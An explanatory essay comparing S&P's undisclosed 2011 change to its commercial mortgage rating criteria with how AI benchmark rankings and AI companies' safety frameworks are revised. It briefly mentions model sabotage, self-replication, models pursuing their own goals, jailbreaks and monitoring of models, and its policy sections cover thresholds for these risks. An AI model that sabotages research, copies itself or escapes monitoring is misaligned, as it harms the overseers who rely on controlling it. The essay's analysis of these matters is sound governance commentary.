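Grimes agreed that the blended constant was an interpretation. His reasoning about the earlier decisions is less convincing. S&P had not published them, and he took this as a sign that they were interpretations. This has some logic, because S&P defined its criteria as its published guidance, but it would let an agency turn any change into an interpretation by not publishing it.

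The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2018), which ended the case, shows that the credit enhancement requirement was between 4.37 and 7.5 percentage points lower than under the disclosed method on seven of the eight deals that S&P assessed with the blended constant. That effect made the switch a material change, regardless of how the guidelines allowed staff to classify it.

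An analysis from August 2011 seems to point the other way. The monitoring group, which still used Table 1, analysed the recent deals by its own method and found no significant difference in credit enhancement. However, it started from actual cash flow, while Duka's group started from a reduced figure, so the monitoring group's stricter constant and higher cash flow roughly offset each other. This gives some support to the complaint about applying stress twice, but investors did not know about either adjustment.

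### What investors and issuers saw

S&P published presale reports for eight deals between February and July 2011. In each report, it printed coverage ratios based on Table 1, although its analysts had used the blended constant to set the credit enhancement.

For the first deal, from Morgan Stanley, S&P gave the bank a coverage ratio of 1.33 and an average constant of 7.62 percent. Investors saw a ratio of 1.20 and a constant of 8.46 percent. Both pairs imply the same cash flow, about 10.1 percent of the loan balance, so the ratios differ only because the constants do. An investor reading the presale would have thought S&P had applied a stricter test to the bonds than it actually had. According to the SEC, banks received the blended figures on at least four deals, and investors typically had about a week to decide whether to buy.

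The presales hinted at the blended constant in one sentence, which said that S&P would "consider both the loan's actual debt constant and a stressed constant". Grimes called this literally true but incomplete, since the analysts were averaging the two. The sentence was also consistent with the March 2010 rule, under which analysts used the higher constant. Kurt Pollem, who worked under Duka, drafted the sentence and she approved it. Some later presales had separate tables for actual and stressed constants, but none for the blend. On 11 July an analyst asked whether Duka wanted to report the blended figures too. Digney replied that Duka wanted the stressed and actual ones.

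Digney blamed sloppiness for the same mistake in the internal records, and said that analysts used old presales as templates for new ones. The SEC's staff thought this could not have been an accident, because the analysts had to find the blended constants in the model's formulas, replace them and run the model again to produce figures that they had not used in the rating.

### How the switch came to light

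On 12 July 2011 S&P published its presale for a deal from Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, with AAA credit enhancement of 14.5 percent. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Motion for Partial Summary Disposition* compares the deal under both constants. With the Table 1 constants, the model would have required 20.5 percent for AAA. The protection for BBB bonds fell by nearly half, from 6.25 to 3.25 percent.

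Within days, investors complained about the low credit enhancement printed in S&P's presale, which one described as "stunning". They did not know about the blended constant. Senior managers then looked into the rating and discovered the averaging. On 28 July S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings for the Goldman deal and for a Freddie Mac deal. The Freddie Mac deal turned out to be the only one of the eight whose credit enhancement the switch had not affected.

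S&P needed three public notices in three weeks to describe its own calculation correctly. In the notice of 5 August, it said it had averaged two coverage ratios, when it had averaged the constants. (In the invented example, averaging the ratios gives 1.07 instead of 1.06.) In the final notice, on 16 August, S&P stated that the results were consistent with its rating definitions and that it would keep using the blended constant. This statement implied more agreement than there had been, since S&P's criteria officers had at first concluded that the 2011 ratings could not stand, and changed their minds after Adelson told them to look again. Adelson also planned to have them check each new deal and refuse to rate any that failed, but he left this out of the notice because it would have amounted to saying that S&P was not following its criteria.

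### The SEC's orders of January 2015

S&P settled with the SEC on 21 January 2015, in the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major rating firm (SEC, 2015). S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to the SEC, $12 million to New York and $7 million to Massachusetts, and not to rate this type of commercial mortgage deal for a year. By comparison, it had earned about $7 million in fees on the six deals it rated with the blended constant before July 2011. S&P admitted some of the facts about those ratings. The SEC's enforcement director said the company had loosened its criteria to win business and then obscured the changes.

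One of the three orders covered by the payment concerned a similar change at S&P. Between October 2012 and June 2014, staff who monitored residential mortgage bonds used a less conservative assumption than the one in the published criteria, bypassed the process for changing criteria, and did not fully disclose their workarounds. S&P self-reported this to the SEC and received a smaller penalty as a result.

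The remaining order dealt with evidence that S&P published in support of new criteria. After losing much of its business in these deals because of the withdrawn ratings, S&P proposed new commercial mortgage criteria in June 2012, with credit enhancement of about 20 percent for AAA. It then published an article suggesting that commercial mortgages had lost about 20 percent on average under extreme conditions, with the Great Depression as its benchmark. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) on this article (the order against Duka has the same title) found that S&P had not adequately disclosed several assumptions. The study included loans made as early as 1900, many of which were never exposed to the Depression. It discounted losses, which made them look smaller. It also left out defaulted loans that took more than three years to resolve, including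 many of the worst.

The senior criteria officer who wrote the article had first calculated losses of more than 50 percent and then settled on about 29.5 percent. He wrote in his notes that he was "not sure of justification" for the 20 percent figure. After discussions with the group that would use the criteria, he excluded the slow cases and arrived at a result that supported the 20 percent figure. He later complained in private that the article had become a "sales pitch" and worried that he might have to answer to the Justice Department or the SEC.

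S&P paid $15 million over the article and the new criteria, without admitting or denying the findings, and had to retract the article and correct the criteria. S&P had written in the criteria that a typical, well-diversified deal would need credit enhancement of about 20 percent for AAA. In its own tests, eight deals with the stated characteristics needed 18.8 percent on average, and the average would have been lower if six of them had not been poorly diversified. Outsiders can examine a published change and its rationale, but they can be misled if the analysis behind the rationale stays private.

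### What the judge decided about Duka

Duka did not settle in 2015. The SEC's enforcement staff accused her of fraud, alleging that she had loosened the criteria to attract business and protect her position. Grimes rejected this in August 2017, finding "no evidence" of a commercial purpose. He concluded that she had acted because her senior analysts had persuaded her that Table 1 made no sense.

Grimes had several reasons. Duka's group was so overworked that by late January 2011 she was considering turning deals away, which is hard to reconcile with fear for her job. S&P had lost business in the second half of 2010 mostly because issuers disliked its contract terms. Grimes also concluded that Parisi had approved the blended constant, partly because Parisi did not object when he learned by email in May 2011 that the group was using it. And in 2012 S&P replaced Table 1 with actual constants.

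"No evidence" is still a strong way to put it. Henschke conceded that people at S&P believed lower credit enhancement would bring in more business. David Jacob, who headed structured finance, testified that after mid-December 2010 the criteria were the main cause of lost deals. Adelson recalled Duka saying that she had not published the blended constant because she did not want to explain why her group and the monitoring group used different methods. Grimes found this remark concerning, but thought she might have meant only that the explanation belonged in a criteria document. Grimes also relied on statements that S&P staff made after July 2011, when they had ratings to defend, that the ratings had been sound.

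The outcome depended partly on which witnesses Grimes heard. The SEC's order quoted a subordinate's sworn testimony that the hint in the presales was "written to be vague" on Duka's instruction. At the hearing, Grimes found no evidence that Duka had given Pollem any directions about the sentence. The SEC's lawyers had wanted to call Pollem, but only after they had finished presenting their case, and Grimes refused. The evidence he did hear is consistent with Duka honestly thinking the old constants were wrong, wanting more deals, or both.

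The disclosure question was much easier. Duka acknowledged agreeing to Parisi's condition. She never told her staff about it or checked that the presales met it, and she admitted that the sentence she approved complied only in part. Some large investors testified that they hardly used S&P's presales, but Grimes held that a reasonable investor would want to know that the disclosed constant might have produced a different rating. He found that she was negligent and that her negligence had contributed to a failure of S&P's internal controls. The SEC's lawyers had asked for top-tier penalties, up to $150,000 per violation, and a ban from the industry. Grimes imposed a $7,500 penalty, a formal censure and an order not to repeat the violations.

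### After the Lucia ruling

This decision never became final. The SEC sent the case back to Grimes, who reported in the SEC's *Order Ratifying Prior Actions* (2018) that neither side wanted to submit new evidence. Then, in 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Lucia v. SEC* that the SEC had improperly appointed its in-house judges. About 130 cases became eligible for a new hearing before a different judge, according to InvestmentNews' *Cases tied to Ray Lucia's challenge of in-house SEC judges*, and Duka's was one of them.

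Duka gave up her right to a new hearing and settled the case on 21 December 2018, without admitting or denying the findings. She paid the same $7,500 and accepted a similar order not to commit the violations again, but the SEC dropped the censure. The settlement repeats the findings of negligence and makes no finding about her motive. The SEC therefore never proved its allegation that she changed the constant to win business, and Grimes's finding that she did not has no legal force.

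Nearly four years of proceedings did not settle why Duka made the switch or what to call it. Grimes had treated the blended constant as an interpretation, while the SEC described it in 2018 as a "changed methodology". They agreed that S&P should have disclosed it, because to reach that conclusion they only had to compare the constant in the model with the constant in the presale. Investors could not make this comparison in 2011 because S&P did not show them the details of its models.

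## How public AI benchmarks and rankings are revised, and by whom

A public AI benchmark usually has an owner, who chooses the questions and keeps the answers. Someone else often runs the test on new models and combines the results with other tests' results in a ranking. Either can change a model's position. Operators of large rankings tend to announce their changes, which S&P failed to do in 2010, but they make changes far more often than a rating agency does.

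### Owners, operators and graders

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions that belongs to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In 2024 they invited experts around the world to submit questions and offered a $500,000 prize pool. A question qualified only if the leading models of the time got it wrong.

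The owners also decide which questions stay. The launch set had 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the owners then used AI search tools to find questions whose answers a model could look up, checked them by hand, removed the easy ones and replaced some of them from a backup pool. That left 2,500 public questions. The owners keep a private set to check whether developers have trained their models on the public one.

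Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, doesn't own HLE, but until October 2026 it counted HLE in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. It used only the 2,158 questions without images. An operator like this also chooses the time limits, the software in which a model works and the AI model that marks the answers. These choices affect scores enough that Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare its scores on GDP.pdf, a test about long documents, with those of the test's owner, Surge AI. The two companies use the same tasks but different graders, and they feed the documents to the models differently.

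The models that grade the answers are made by companies whose own models are ranked. An OpenAI model grades at least some of the answers in five tests that make up 60 percent of the index. This does not necessarily favour OpenAI, and Anthropic models lead four of the five tests. For its own test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a grader gives higher scores to models from its own family.

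### Why tests need editing

The most common reason for revising a benchmark is saturation, when the best models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, once the standard test of general knowledge, by the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) described Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

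Public questions and their answers also get copied across the web, where developers gather training data, so a model may have seen the answer to a question meant to test its reasoning. Owners can keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are good or whether an edit improved them.

Faulty questions or marking can make scores too high or too low. Weak checks in KernelBench, a test of low-level programming, overstated how often models wrote correct code by about 31 percent. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to websites broke the marking program, which then understated performance on browser tasks by 28 percent. Nobody had edited OSWorld, so a test can change even when its owner leaves it alone.

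An owner can make a saturated test useful again by changing only the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 easy questions, tested 18 models several times on groups of related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its tries are independent, its chance of being right at least once in four tries is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and its chance of meeting a strict rule that requires all four to be right is p⁴. For p = 0.97, these chances are almost 100 percent and 89 percent. Under the strict rule, the five best models averaged 85.8 percent.

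Google chose the questions and the rule, and its own models compete on the test. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model nonetheless came first, with 92.4 percent. Google has published only about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders cannot inspect the rest.

### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against published research and concluded that about 29 percent conflicted with it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that the expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. HLE's owners ran their own check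 and put the error rate at 18 percent.

The way the owners collected questions probably made errors more likely. Contributors earned prizes for questions that models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 18 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right scores 82 percent. A model could score higher only by reproducing the errors, for instance because it had memorised the key.

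The owners eventually issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis switched to it in October 2026. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each got 78 percent of the reasoning questions right, but on knowledge Opus got 58 percent and Astra 50. The equal split gives Opus 68 percent overall and Astra 64. A set with three quarters of its questions on reasoning would also be defensible, and would have given scores of 73 and 71, halving Opus's lead.

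The switch also added 272 questions with images, which Artificial Analysis had left out of its version of the old test. A model that cannot read images gets only the text of these questions, but they still count towards its score. A reader who compares a model's old and new scores sees only the combined effect of cleaning up wrong answers and adding questions with images.

### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

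Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its Intelligence Index in the first eleven months of 2026, including four that it introduced in September. It lists the changes in each. The first, in January, removed three tests that, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Although no model had become worse, the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

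On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5, the largest revision since January. The table compares the weights in version 5 with those in version 4.3, from September.

| Test | Who built it | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 | Private questions or answers in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | Artificial Analysis | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Zapier | 5% | 5% | Yes |
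| GDP.pdf (long documents) | Surge AI | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | OpenAI wrote the tasks | 10% | removed | |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | Artificial Analysis | 5% | removed | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Stanford, the Laude Institute and volunteers | 10% | 10% | No |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | Academic researchers | 10% | removed | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Cognition | not included | 15% | Yes |
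| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Stanford and partners | not included | 15% | No |
| CritPt (physics) | Physicists | 10% | 10%, harder questions only | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | Artificial Analysis | 15% | 15%, revised | Yes |
| HLE (academic questions) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond | No |

Tests that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged make up 35 percent of the new index, revised tests another 35 percent, and new tests 30 percent. To revise the physics test, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 problems out of 70 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the remaining 40. A model with that score that also solved all 30 dropped problems would get 84 percent on the full set.

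Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in first place with 58 points, but the order behind it changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached second place on 28 September. A month later, GPT-6 Astra was second with 57 points, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 55, and Sonnet was fourth at best. Artificial Analysis had already ranked Astra in early September, before Sonnet reached second, so the new criteria probably explain why Astra later passed it.

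First place depended on the weights too. Opus beat Astra by four points on FrontierCode and lost to it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science, and each test counts for 15 percent. If Artificial Analysis had left out FrontierCode and given its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, about enough to erase Opus's lead.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell much further behind. The best of them trailed the leader by three points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where the best was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights had not yet been released). Private questions might explain the wider gap if open-weight developers had tuned their models to public tests, but the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public. Because both tests are new, developers had had little time to train on them, so the scores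 don't show whether the old index overrated open-weight models or the new one underrates them.

The coding tests changed fastest. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench, a widely cited set of competition programming problems, in January. In June it adopted Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model completes 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer. In September it replaced this with the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and also changed the software that connects the model to the computer. It dropped SciCode in October, a month after extending the test's time limit because the grader was failing code that was correct but slow.

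An operator that revises its index often could time a change to help or hurt a particular model launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in September that it had held back updates to keep its index stable while companies released major models. It then made an interim update on 4 September, the day after it published its first results for GPT-6 Astra, and explained that models were improving so fast that an update was needed. The explanation is reasonable, but when several companies release models every month, there may be no neutral date for an update.

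### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024. It contained several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians, and no model at the time solved more than 2 percent of them. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revision of its paper. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

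Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 to check for overfitting.

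Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent, lower than OpenAI's result. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have let the model use more computing power. OpenAI's result may also have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, and the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

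Since then, Epoch has disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark. Readers can now allow for the conflict of interest, but OpenAI still owns many of the questions used to test its models. This conflict goes further than the one in credit ratings, where bond issuers did not own the methodology used to rate their bonds.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators rank the models using millions of these votes instead of an answer key. They can revise the criteria by changing the rules on which models take part, how often each model appears and which scores become public.

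*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4.

Testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score is ratings shopping with a single agency. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be, on average, about 20 points above the version's true level. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points.

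They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. That test uses Arena questions but an AI judge, so the gain among human voters could be smaller.

The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. They disputed some of the paper's figures, including its count of open models. They also argued that a released model's score comes to depend on new votes, so any gain from luck fades. This answers the objection about chance fairly well, but it does not address the advantage of testing 27 versions on the Arena's own voters, which lets a developer learn what those voters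 like. Several of the paper's leading researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, so the critics too had an interest in the rules.

The operators had tightened their policy earlier that April, after Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and was not the version it released. The operators said that Meta had not interpreted the policy as they expected. The released version ranked far lower. The project has since become a company, which raised $100 million from investors in May 2025. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of the companies in its public ranking can now be its customers.

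### Who gains from an edit

Rating agencies before 2008 gained from lenient criteria, but most benchmark owners earn nothing from a high score. They want people to use and talk about their tests, and interest fades once every model passes, so they have a reason to make the tests harder. They can take this too far. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has faulty questions partly because its owners rewarded difficulty more than accuracy.

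Developers care more about their position relative to competitors than about their absolute scores. If an operator makes a test harder, every score may fall, but a company whose lead grows still gains. The clearest opportunities for favouritism are therefore the choice of tests and their weights. Many of the people who make these choices have business ties to AI developers. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, and Cognition, which built FrontierCode, sells its own coding agents. Artificial Analysis sells private testing to AI companies, although its founders say that nobody pays for a place in the public ranking. None of this shows that anyone has changed a weight to favour a client, and the published weights let outsiders look for signs of favouritism.

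Developers can also shop among benchmarks, more cheaply than issuers could shop among rating agencies. Anyone can run a public test for the cost of computing, without hiring its owner, and a company can leave a bad result out of its launch announcement. Six different models from five companies lead the nine tests in version 5. Moonshot could truthfully advertise that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 percent. On FrontierCode, which also tests coding, the best open-weight model scored 28 percent.

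An index that runs the same tests on every model makes this kind of selection harder, because a developer can't leave out the test on which its model does worst. It also gives the operator's changes to the index more influence over the result. A developer that dislikes a change can still quote a retired test, or a ranking that weights the tests differently.

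## How AI companies change their own danger thresholds

When an AI company's model reaches a capability threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, and sometimes to stop work until they are ready. A low place in a public ranking creates no such obligation, though the company may lose some customers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares developers' safety frameworks. The common elements include conditions for halting development and plans for changing the framework itself.

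### From a test result to a delay

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

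No single test measures this. When OpenAI assessed its Astra model in the summer of 2026, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that Astra's training data had included some of the test material, so they built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI then had to judge whether these results covered "many" well-protected systems, and another reader of the same results might have decided they did not.

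The people who make decisions about danger thresholds work for the company that bears the burden of any measures those decisions require. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced that summer used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and it also held back its largest planned training run. A developer that wants to avoid such burdens can weaken the measures a threshold triggers without changing the threshold or the tests. This is easy to miss because the definition of danger stays the same.

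### Anthropic's edits from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026, which it still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps old versions online, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the edits. In the table, "looser" means an edit allows less testing or weaker safeguards, or makes a threshold harder to reach.

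| Version | Edit | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that the model is far from the threshold replaces tests named in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Mixed |
| 2.0 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing crowded out better testing | Looser |
| 2.0 | Signs that a model can copy itself and survive unaided lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify them | Looser |
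| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research ability | Early warning of very fast progress | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To show when existing safeguards would no longer be enough | Tighter |
| 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Needless complexity | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers several kinds of insider | The main threats don't depend on theft by insiders | Looser |
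| 3.0, February 2026 | A promise of adequate safeguards whatever rivals do becomes a recommendation to the industry; regular risk reports begin | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Clearer, and looser than the rejected reading |
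| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust may request outside review of risk reports | None in the changelog | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | To fit the threat of concern | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not meet the AI research threshold | Such a trend may not accelerate | Looser |

The first row is the hardest to classify. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic specified its tests beforehand. Since October 2024, it has had to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. This is stricter in principle, because an unclear result now counts against the company. But Anthropic's staff write the case and its executives accept it. Outsiders can also compare a score with a fixed limit much more easily than they can judge an argument.

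The 2024 edits also came after Anthropic had failed to follow the old policy exactly. Anthropic (2026) lists four such failures, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In one area, it had not designed the tests to give the required safety margin, which meant warning of a dangerous model while it was still about a sixfold increase in computing power away. The new policy dropped the figure because nobody could measure such a margin with confidence. Anthropic had also replaced its tests of autonomy without amending the old policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment, and the new text removed the ambiguity. The fourth failure was leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it was the only one Anthropic addressed by changing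 its practice without changing the policy.

Each explanation is reasonable on its own. A three-day delay hardly matters, and a margin that nobody can measure offers no protection. Still, a developer that misses a requirement can either meet it late or rewrite it, and Anthropic mostly rewrote its requirements. To its credit, it published the list, which S&P did not do when its analysts departed from the commercial mortgage criteria in 2010.

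### The security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The standard had excluded from the threats it covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the influence of a foreign government. The amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders of any kind. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

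Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the standard had never needed to cover these people. One threat behind the standard was that many users with little expertise would get help with biological weapons. Anthropic said they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft of the model's weights, which few employees could steal anyway. It considered theft generally irrelevant to the other threat, a model that sabotages research inside the company.

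The argument is reasonable, but it didn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the change at the time, saying that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. Because of the timing, outsiders could no longer find out whether Opus 4 would have met the old standard, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed it.

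### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other companies did the same. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy split this commitment between two columns of a table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

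The reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite therefore reflects a forecast about competitors more than it corrects a drafting error, and the company has a financial stake in that forecast.

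Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable but also a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without clear tripwires, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alerts people to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Anthropic was giving up commitments that people had relied on.

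In exchange, Anthropic required itself to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one merely because it can't reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has met at least one goal so far, completing a system for finding jailbreaks automatically in October 2026, almost three months before its target date.

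### The moving definition of AI research ability

The threshold Anthropic has edited most concerns models that could do AI research themselves. Such models might speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

In March 2025 Anthropic divided this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

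Version 3.0 followed two weeks later with a different threshold, which described AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the text contained two conditions, either of which is enough to cross the threshold. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That is a far higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher, which is no longer enough to cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and discusses that danger in its risk reports, so the change is less drastic than it looks.

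The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Let r be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Let e be the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and f the fastest rate that developers kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. The condition requires

r ≥ 2 × max(e, f).

It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, in a way that makes even faster progress likely. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold gain becomes an 81-fold gain.

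In the April edit, Anthropic specified that the rate of progress in AI capabilities had to double. Some readers had thought the threshold might refer to researchers' productivity, which is easier to double because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power. The company wrote on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. The same claim appears in the changelog, but with a note that the edit involved "some substantive changes" to match the underlying intent.

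The July edit dealt with a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose the fastest past rate was 1.0. Chips then run short, and the rate would fall to 0.6 without AI, but with AI it is 1.3. AI has more than doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, yet r is well short of 2.0. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend might simply continue. That reason is coherent, but the threshold also governs how well Anthropic protects its models from theft, and a model that doubles a laboratory's output is worth stealing even when chips are scarce.

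These edits did not postpone the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the July wording is "observe or expect".

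Reaching the threshold now has milder consequences than it once would have. In 2024 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by pursuing ambitious security projects and logging all critical AI development inside the company. It must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

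In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, making it harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. The 2025 version covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. Now a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is more demanding than uplift. But the team it helps needs only millions of dollars and some well-trained recent PhDs, and there are many more such teams than state programmes.

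### OpenAI's 2025 framework and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version put more emphasis on misaligned models inside the company. In its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new version clearly better but criticized it for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

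OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Under the old framework, a model would have been rated Critical if its messages could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to supply many of the answers but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Removing the category loosens the framework more than rewording the persuasion threshold could have, because no level of persuasive ability now triggers anything under it.

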